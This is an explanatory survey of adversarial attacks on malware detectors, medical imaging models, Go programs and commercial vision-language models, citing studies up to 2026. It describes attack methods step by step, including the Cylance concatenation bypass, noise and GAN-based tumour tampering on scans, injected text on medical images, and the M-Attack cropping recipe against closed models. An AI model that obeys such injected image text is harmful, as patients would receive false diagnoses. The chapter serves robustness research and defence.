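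In the closest comparison, people had much more information. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) asked 72 novices and 38 experts to judge 20 programs from reports on their contents and behaviour (*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*). People mostly relied on what a program did when it ran, while two machine learning models often relied on fixed properties of the file. When the models received only the information that experts had chosen to look at, they did worse than random guessing. An attacker can therefore mislead a model by rewriting unused parts of a file, without changing the behaviour that people mostly rely on.

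Users can't be relied on to catch malware that the filter misses. In a study described in the University of Waterloo's *You're better at spotting malware than you think*, 36 people decided whether to install programs recommended by fake coworkers. They identified malware with 75% accuracy overall, and novices with 68%.

### Publishing a production model

Google released Magika to help other software identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable tool. By late 2025 it had more than a million downloads a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). Nasr and colleagues also argue that publishing a model can improve security, because outsiders can study it, find its weaknesses and help to fix them.

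The objection is that publication gives attackers the same opportunity. Fratantonio and colleagues warned in their own paper that attackers might use the open model to design small changes that fool it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that there is a risk even when a company keeps a large model private but releases a smaller version for phones and similar devices. In tests on 19 networks, access to the smaller version made the large one up to 100 times more vulnerable, and the risk was greater when the two were more similar.

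Hong and colleagues proposed training the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. Nasr and colleagues tried this on Magika. It hindered an attacker who used only the public model, but not one who trained additional surrogates in the same way.

Google's mistake was running an exact copy of the public model in Gmail, not the decision to publish one. Nasr and colleagues argue that the public version gives attackers no advantage if the private version has a secret key. That conclusion rests on the developers' own tests, and an independent attack would be a stronger check. Google still publishes Magika, and version 1.0, released in November 2025, recognises more than 200 file types.

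Keeping everything private would not have ruled out an attack either, because anyone can send files to their own Gmail account and see which ones arrive. A company that installs its model on customers' computers has even less control over what attackers can learn.

### The Cylance bypass

The antivirus company Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, encrypted its model but shipped it inside a product that ran on customers' machines. In July 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had taken the product apart and found a simple way to fool it. They left the code in malicious files unchanged and added text that the model associated with legitimate software.

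Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that Cylance's model converted each file into 7,000 features and scored it from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). The added text raised the score of one well-known hacking tool from −852 to 999. The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

The researchers said they were not AI experts, and they did not need gradients. Wittel and Wu had used much the same trick on spam filters by adding common English words to a message. In both cases, a large amount of harmless content outweighed the harmful part in the model's classification.

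BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass" and that it affected only one component of the product, in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability notice, reports Cylance's estimate of the success rate as 50% and adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Skylight Cyber also ran some of the altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component stopped them. This is good evidence that the problem extended beyond the model, at least for those programs.

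BlackBerry added checks for tampering, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing company SE Labs had altered files in similar ways and that the updated product caught every one. Skylight Cyber said at about the same time that the home edition was still vulnerable. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still find new methods by manipulating the remaining features, and advised companies to keep using signatures and other traditional checks alongside machine learning.

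### Newer tests of malware detectors

Laboratory attacks on malware detectors still often succeed. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained a program to alter Android malware using only the detector's verdict, without scores or gradients. The program succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against seven detectors. Training the detectors on the altered files made them more robust.

Results for commercial products vary more. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) submitted altered malware to VirusTotal, which ran 70 antivirus engines at the time. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, but some of the others missed many of the files. An average would therefore be a poor guide to any one product, as with the road-sign readers in cars.

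Fragile verdicts also occur outside machine learning, so replacing a neural network with handwritten rules would not remove the problem. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 commercial antivirus products, which mostly combine fixed patterns with other methods. For 93% of the malware samples, detection depended on fewer than 20 bytes.

Combining several detection methods helps, but the result depends on how they are combined. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a detector with three stages: signatures, a model that analyzes the file, and a slower model that analyzes the program as it runs in an emulator. In the most robust version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the signatures were secret, but only about 25% once the attacker knew them.

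To save time, other versions skipped the emulator when the file-inspecting model was confident. The fastest of these to train caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms. But an attacker could avoid the last stage by making the file-inspecting model confident that a file was safe. The last stage also stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it, because its model was trained on too few examples.

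The most robust version sent the emulator every file that the first two stages had not identified as malware, and took at least four seconds per file on average. At that speed, checking 100 billion files a week would require about 660,000 copies of the system running continuously.

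## Medical images

Doctors can judge a scan for themselves, so hospitals have a human check that malware filters lack. How well this check works depends on what the attacker changes.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked three yes-or-no classifiers modelled on leading published systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. They used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, which is about 5/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. They designed the perturbations for the black-box attacks on a separately trained surrogate. They also tried a conspicuous patch that works on any image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

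| Input | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image of the wrong class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The classifiers chose between only two answers, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker reversed every correct diagnosis. The classifiers' average confidence in the wrong answers was 100% under the white-box noise attack.

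The surrogates had the same design as their targets, which helped the black-box attacks. But a real attacker could often guess the design, because most published medical classifiers adapt one of a few networks trained on ImageNet. Medical images are also highly standardised, so attackers don't have to allow for changing angles and light, as they would with a road sign.

### Billing and insurance as a motive

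In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Samuel Finlayson says a doctor would be unlikely to fake a cancer diagnosis with an adversarial example because "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argue that money is a more likely motive. They put medical fraud in the US at $250 billion and describe "upcoding", in which doctors bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed.

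Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels the mole malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could send a photograph of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could then check whose skin the photograph shows, since medical images are often distinctive enough to identify the patient. But the dermatologist could instead take a genuine photograph of the patient's mole and add faint noise that makes the classifier label it malignant. This photograph would pass the identity check and look unchanged to an auditor. Borderline moles would be the safest choice for the dermatologist, because experts disagree about them.

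An insurer could also add noise to retinal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could alter scans taken after treatment to make a tumour seem smaller. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues also imagine a doctor who knows that a patient needs an opioid and words the record so that an algorithm approves the prescription. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that adversarial examples resemble workarounds that fix mistakes, and that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues' recommendations may do more harm than good. This objection fits the opioid case well, but it doesn't excuse a dermatologist who removes healthy moles.

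The argument from fraud shows convincingly that people have a motive to cheat, but less convincingly that they would use adversarial examples to do it. It assumes that insurers will let image classifiers decide payments, which was mostly a prediction in 2019. Someone who controls both the image and the bill also has easier ways to cheat, so adding faint noise to the image becomes worthwhile only once insurers have blocked those.

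### Adding and removing cancer

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues changed the tissue shown in mammograms. They collected 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer, and trained a classifier to tell cancer from healthy tissue. They then trained two generative adversarial networks (GANs), one to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images and one to remove it from images of cancer. In a GAN, one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

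The classifier correctly labeled 44 of 74 real cancer images and 319 of 364 healthy ones. Removing the cancer from the 44 images reversed its answer for 42 of them (95.5%), and inserting cancer into the 319 healthy images reversed it for 209 (65.5%). Together, the alterations reversed 69.1% of the correct answers.

If faint noise is added to an image of a healthy breast, a radiologist can still see that the breast is healthy and reject the model's answer of "cancer". Altering the tissue shown in the image changes the visible evidence, so the model may interpret the image correctly and still be wrong about the patient. Such images count as adversarial examples only if "the correct answer" means the patient's true condition. Adversarial training cannot solve the problem of altered tissue, because a model that learned to ignore the appearance of a tumour would be useless.

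Zhou and colleagues asked five breast radiologists to tell real images from altered ones in a set split evenly between the two. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and took a second test on new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes identified, before and after training | Real images accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
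| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

On average, the radiologists identified 46% of the fakes before training and 49% afterwards. The one with seven years' experience did well. The least experienced did little better than guessing at first, and after training she rejected real images more often than fakes.

The radiologists in the test knew that they might see fakes, which would make detection easier than in clinical work. But they also worked with reduced resolution and had no patient histories or earlier scans, which would make detection harder. A tumour that suddenly vanished would stand out in a comparison with earlier scans. Unlike in clinical work, the radiologists also made no diagnoses.

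*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether altered scans lead to wrong diagnoses. Its program cuts a small block out of a three-dimensional CT scan, fills it with generated tissue that does or does not contain lung cancer, and pastes it back. Three radiologists diagnosed 70 altered scans and 30 real ones. They found cancer in 99% of the scans with an inserted tumour and declared 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. Even when they knew about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an inserted tumour and 87% of those with a removed one. A leading lung cancer screening model got every altered scan wrong. The sample of three radiologists is small, but the effect is too large to dismiss.

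### Convolutional networks and transformers on pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and software can classify scans of these slices. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer. Both models classified a kidney cancer by subtype, with 897 patients used for training and 249 others for testing.

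The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). With two classes, this is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The attack was PGD.

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
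| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

On stomach cancer, the ordinary convolutional network's score fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at the largest of these budgets, and the transformer again resisted better. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues suggest this is because the transformer kept the classes further apart in its internal features and had smaller gradients. They conclude that pathology products should use transformers.

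Their own results give only limited support for that advice. By AUC, the adversarially trained convolutional network did better than either transformer at every attack strength, although the adversarially trained transformer misclassified fewer individual pieces of a slide at the two higher strengths. The allowed changes were also tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, even 0.0015 is about 0.4/255, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

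At a budget of 0.1, the transformer's advantage almost disappeared. PGD succeeded on 64.0% of images with the ordinary convolutional network and 60.9% with the transformer. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give this result little weight because such noise is at the threshold of human perception. But the one doctor they tested noticed the noise only once it reached about 0.13 or 0.19, depending on the model. They report no results for budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range that includes the commonly used budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

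### One pattern against many foundation models

Newer pathology software often relies on foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The foundation model converts each piece of a slide into a list of features, and a small classifier turns those features into an answer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, searched for a single noise pattern δ that would spoil the features of any slide. Write F(x) for the features of picture x. The search minimises the average, over many pictures, of

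cos(F(x), F(x + δ)),

which is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The attacker does not need to know the diagnosis or choose a wrong one. The search took about 13 minutes on 900 images, with changes of up to 20 brightness levels.

The researchers designed the pattern on one model, UNI2-h, whose accuracy on nine types of tissue fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, about what guessing would give. The same pattern reduced Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%, although the researchers had used neither model to design it. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. All seven main models tested were transformers, so choosing a transformer is not enough protection.

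The damage was smaller for whole slides, which hospitals need answers about. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides, with a pattern designed on its own image encoder. Its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. On whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which helps to determine treatment, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

Blurring the images stopped the original pattern from working but also removed detail that pathologists need, and a pattern designed to withstand blurring still worked. Adding specially trained inputs to each model raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's to 10.0%. A separate detector did much better, catching 99.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean ones, although an adaptive attack might evade it.

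### Models that describe scans in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six such models with 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and photographs of skin. Their method marks the area that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it untouched. It then changes ten patches of background by up to 16/255, so that four surrogate models respond as if the picture contained a false diagnosis. An extra term in the search draws the surrogates' attention away from the diseased area.

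A language model scored each attack from 0 to 1, with high scores for attacks that changed the diagnosis to another plausible one. Attacks on the open model InternVL scored 0.79, compared with about 0.46 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for the medical model MedVLM-R1. Without the attention term, the score for attacks on Gemini fell to 0.27. One attack changed a report of a possible brain tumour to a report of a normal scan.

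These scores are not success rates. Gemini's score was already 0.33 at a budget of 4/255 and hardly higher at 8/255, so part of it may reflect mistakes the model makes anyway. The paper says the changes deceive human experts, but the raters were three medical interns working under a senior expert.

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, report success rates for only 18 images of confirmed cancers. White-box attacks on MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded more than 80% of the time. Transfer attacks succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5, 37% on MedGemma, 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. With so few images, the ranking is uncertain, and newer versions of the models may behave differently.

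Adversarial training can help here too. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray et al., 2025) reports that ordinary medical models fell from 95% accuracy to about 25% under PGD attacks, while a model with adversarial training and randomized smoothing kept 84.45%. Because smoothing adds random noise, a standard PGD test may overstate the model's robustness.

An attacker can also write instructions on the image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) added text telling the model to say that the organ looked healthy, sometimes in tiny or low-contrast letters. The share of cancers GPT-4o missed rose from 22% to 89%. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) placed false statements such as "No bleeding detected" over surgical videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy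 fell from 80% to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout. These attacks need no surrogate or gradients, so they are probably the easier option against vision-language models.

### Who could alter a scan

The person who makes the image is the easiest attacker to imagine. A dermatologist who photographs a mole can edit the file before sending it, without breaking into any system. Finlayson and colleagues add that an eye doctor could alter every picture by sticking a patch on the camera lens.

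An outsider needs access to the hospital's systems. Scanners send their images to a central server, called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), from which radiologists retrieve them. Mirsky and colleagues found 842 such servers exposed to the internet. In a covert test at a working hospital, they connected a device to a CT scanner's network, then intercepted and altered scans. Clusmann and colleagues note that an attacker could also use discs that patients bring from outside clinics, or the connection to an external company that runs the model.

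Someone with this access could also insert or remove a tumour, which is far more effective than adding faint noise if a doctor makes the final decision, because it deceives both the doctor and the model. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this to frighten a political candidate out of an election or claim on an insurance policy, or might alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. Faint noise makes most sense when a model decides alone, or when the attacker expects someone to inspect the scan later.

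No real attack of this kind appears to have been documented. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that nobody had yet found one in health care, and the later studies described here, up to July 2026, present their attacks as experiments. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

Tampering would be easier to find if the scanner computed a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stored it securely when it took the image. Investigators could later compare it with the hash of the file that the model received. This would detect both faint noise and altered tissue, but not a patch on the lens or a change made before the scanner computed the hash.

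### When the doctor also sees the model's answer

Suppose an attacker alters 100 scans that show cancer so that the model reports all of them as healthy. A radiologist working alone would find a share s of the cancers. If she sees the model's answer first, she adopts it without further thought in a share r of cases, and the number of cancers she finds is

100 × s × (1 − r).

For faint noise, the illustrative values are 90% for s and 30% for r. For removed tumours, the radiologists' results in Mirsky and colleagues' first test suggest that s is about 6%.

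| Who reads the scan | Cancers found, faint noise | Cancers found, tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologist who does not see the model's answer | 90 | 6 |
| Radiologist who sees the model's answer first | 63 | 4 |

Review by radiologists therefore prevents most of the harm from faint noise, but showing them the model's wrong answer first raises the number of missed cancers from 10 to 37. If the hospital sends radiologists only the scans that the model flags, they never see these 100 scans, so the first row of the table applies.

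Hiding the model's answer also has a drawback, because a good model helps on ordinary scans. If it raises the radiologist's detection rate from 90% to 94% when there is no attack, showing the answer first does more good than harm on average as long as attackers attack fewer than about 13% of all cancer scans (4/31), though it still makes a missed cancer more likely for the patients they target.

A hospital can keep much of the benefit by having the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the model's answer. If the two disagree, she looks again, which protects against attacks that add faint noise to the image. If the attacker has removed the tumour from the image, she and the model will probably agree on the wrong answer, and the hospital would need an earlier scan, another test or a stored hash of the original image to discover the mistake.

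## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Most of the models discussed so far are no better than people at their task, so their gross errors might simply reflect limited ability. If so, the errors should disappear as models improve. The board game Go is a good test of this because its best programs have been far stronger than any human player for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to beginners but wins 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was vulnerable even though Go looks like an easy game in which to be robust. An opponent has at most 362 possible moves per turn. Every opponent is trying to win, so a program that nearly always wins has presumably learned to cope with hostile play. These programs also learn by playing millions of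 games against themselves, which resembles adversarial training, and idealised versions of this self-play provably lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

### An attack made of legal moves

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that an attacker has trained to make a particular opponent fail. It plays legal moves for a whole game, rather than slightly altering an existing position, and steers KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. The attack has no perturbation budget because the rules of Go already limit what the attacker can do.

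These positions are adversarial examples under the broader definition of Gilmer and colleagues, but not under the strict one, which requires an original input whose correct answer stays the same. As with images, the attacker finds the weakness by searching against the model, and the model is often highly confident in its wrong answer.

### Training the adversary

KataGo's network takes a position and returns a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then looks ahead by exploring a tree of continuations. On its own turns, it next explores the move c with the highest value of

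V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average estimate over the continuations explored after c, and p(c) is the network's probability for c. KataGo has explored n(c) positions after c and N in total from the current position. The second term, weighted by the constant α, favours plausible moves that KataGo has explored little. Each addition to the tree counts as one visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

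The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters or compute gradients. The attacker trained a much smaller network, starting from random parameters.

1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
2. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
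3. Once it wins often enough (half its games at first, three-quarters later), it faces a stronger opponent. The series runs from an early, weak KataGo to the latest version with 131,072 visits per move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games. The researchers had switched off the features that make KataGo follow human customs for ending a game, which some people suspected were the cause. They then blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which found a deeper weakness. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

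### The ring that KataGo does not save

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty crossing next to it. Players score for their stones and for the empty crossings they surround, so losing one large group can decide the game.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary played white and KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small square of four white stones, which looked almost certain to be captured. KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring with white stones.

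The black ring now lay between a white island and a white wall. Black could still easily save it, for example by capturing the island, which would open up space in the middle. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere until move 189, when the adversary made the ring's capture unavoidable. In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for almost the whole game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

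David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network passes information about empty crossings from stone to stone around the ring and does not detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same crossings repeatedly, so a ring with three left might look as safe as a group with nine. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them.

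Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built a small position in which black is winning and showed it to a strong program of their own. The program gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate of white's chance fell to 1.7%, although black was winning in both versions. This is very close to an ordinary adversarial example.

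### Looking further ahead

More search makes the attack less successful, but even impractical amounts do not stop it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

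More search corrects some of the mistakes. In ten positions where KataGo had played a losing move from a winning position with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But the search uses the same network to judge positions, so a ring can look safe until the search gets close to the capture. Adversaries trained against deeper search also set longer traps. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

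### People using the trick, and people facing it

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He then played without computer help against the strongest bot on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo, and won 14 of 15 games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls this a rare human win since AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost unbeatable. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the trick is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

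The adversary is a poor player. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary was using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have made it lose some games. Beginners therefore beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats champions. Earlier researchers had argued that such loops become rarer as players get stronger.

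Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. People have also used the trick to beat several more programs.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against the updated KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

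Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own defence. For the second, they alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way a convolutional network combines small local patterns to represent the board.

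| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins (defender's visits per move) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, from an attacker outside the series | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
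| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo unnecessarily gives away two stones and expects to take one back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The adversary then brings a dead group back to life. Wu added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and that ring attack won 3% at 4,096 visits.

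The larger ring still worked. Tseng and colleagues found it by training an earlier adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 they estimate KataGo's training took. Including the adversary's earlier training, the attack used about 9% as much compute as training KataGo. Pelrine copied the attack by hand and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

The arms race gave some protection. At 4,096 visits, the two attackers from outside the series won only 4% and 5% of games. But the defence also made the program slightly weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of its games against the network it started from. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

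The transformer result from Tseng and colleagues is good evidence that convolution alone does not cause the weakness. Their transformer won two of three games against professionals, yet even the original adversary, trained only on KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself rarely faces an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

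A design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has had more success. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used this design to cut the average success of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, Tseng and colleagues say that the test used existing ring positions, and their results suggest that an adversary trained against the new network would succeed more often.

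They also proposed training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a different two-player game. Programs trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a new opponent trained against each of them eventually won more than half the time. Another approach is to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches, without first training an adversary, for situations that a program handles badly. This could speed up the cycle of attack and defense, though the defender would still have to generalize from the examples.

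The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing that month.

### Does ability bring robustness?

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its play and consistently do much better. This extends the idea of a gross error from labels to decisions. None of the defended programs meets the standard, because an amateur can answer these attacks correctly almost every time. People also see the rings as the same trick, so someone who can stop one can stop the others. The programs learned to stop particular rings and then lost to slightly different ones.

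Greater skill can make the problem worse. As they trained, the transformer and a comparison convolutional network both became stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues saw a possible reason when they tested an early version of their attack on an early, weak KataGo. The weak program made many unnecessary defensive moves, which stronger players learn to avoid, and some of these moves happened to save its stones.

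This is strong evidence that high ability does not guarantee robustness, even in a game where both seem to require the same skills. Ability can still help, since deeper search and extra training both made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because nobody can play a million games against an unchanging copy of a champion to look for weaknesses. But a human champion who lost to a trick would watch for it in the next game, while KataGo will keep losing to it until someone retrains it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

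## Vision-language models in commercial products

Vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learn from enormous collections of pictures and text, a much broader training than that of KataGo, which plays only one game, but they also make gross errors on altered pictures. People use these models to screen uploads, describe photographs and operate web browsers. In tests published in September and October 2026, attackers who could not see inside the models made most of them describe a scene the attackers chose more than half the time.

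### How the attack reaches a closed model

A vision-language model usually passes a picture through an encoder, which turns it into lists of features that the language part of the model uses. Companies keep their encoders secret, but anyone can download CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. Closed models respond to many of the same features, so a perturbation designed on CLIP often transfers to them.

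The attacker starts with a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture, which the model should describe instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three versions of CLIP as surrogates for their method, M-Attack, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*.

1. Cut a random piece covering at least half of the altered source picture and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target picture.
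2. Run both pieces through each surrogate and compute the cosine similarity of their features, as in the attack on pathology models.
3. Move every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the average similarity, without going more than 16/255 from the original.
4. Repeat 300 times.

The random cropping matters most. When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures instead, the features matched the target's more closely on the surrogates, but the attack transferred worst because the perturbation had overfitted to those encoders. With cropping, each part of the picture has to resemble the target, so the perturbation picks up details that other models also recognise.

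To measure success, Li and colleagues had the attacked model describe both the altered picture and the target. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 pictures with a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% against o1, but only 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With smaller budgets, it succeeded much less often against some models.

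| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. Li and colleagues also gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". At 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures, at least half the keywords for 54%, and all the keywords for 13%.

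### Tests on models from 2026

Two later studies used 1,000 pairs of pictures, the same budget of 16/255 and a stricter threshold of 0.5. They also developed stronger attacks.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares features from several of the surrogates' later layers, whereas earlier attacks used only the last. Its search also penalises differences between the surrogates' similarity scores. For example, one perturbation might reach similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on three surrogates, and another 0.4 on all three. Both average 0.4, but the search scores the second higher because it depends less on features peculiar to one encoder.

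In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues match small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole pictures. They also vary the brightness and colour balance at every step, much as attackers of road signs vary the viewing angle. In a smaller test, leaving out these variations cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

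| Model | Study | M-Attack (2025) | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Nie and colleagues, September 2026 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | Nie and colleagues, September 2026 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
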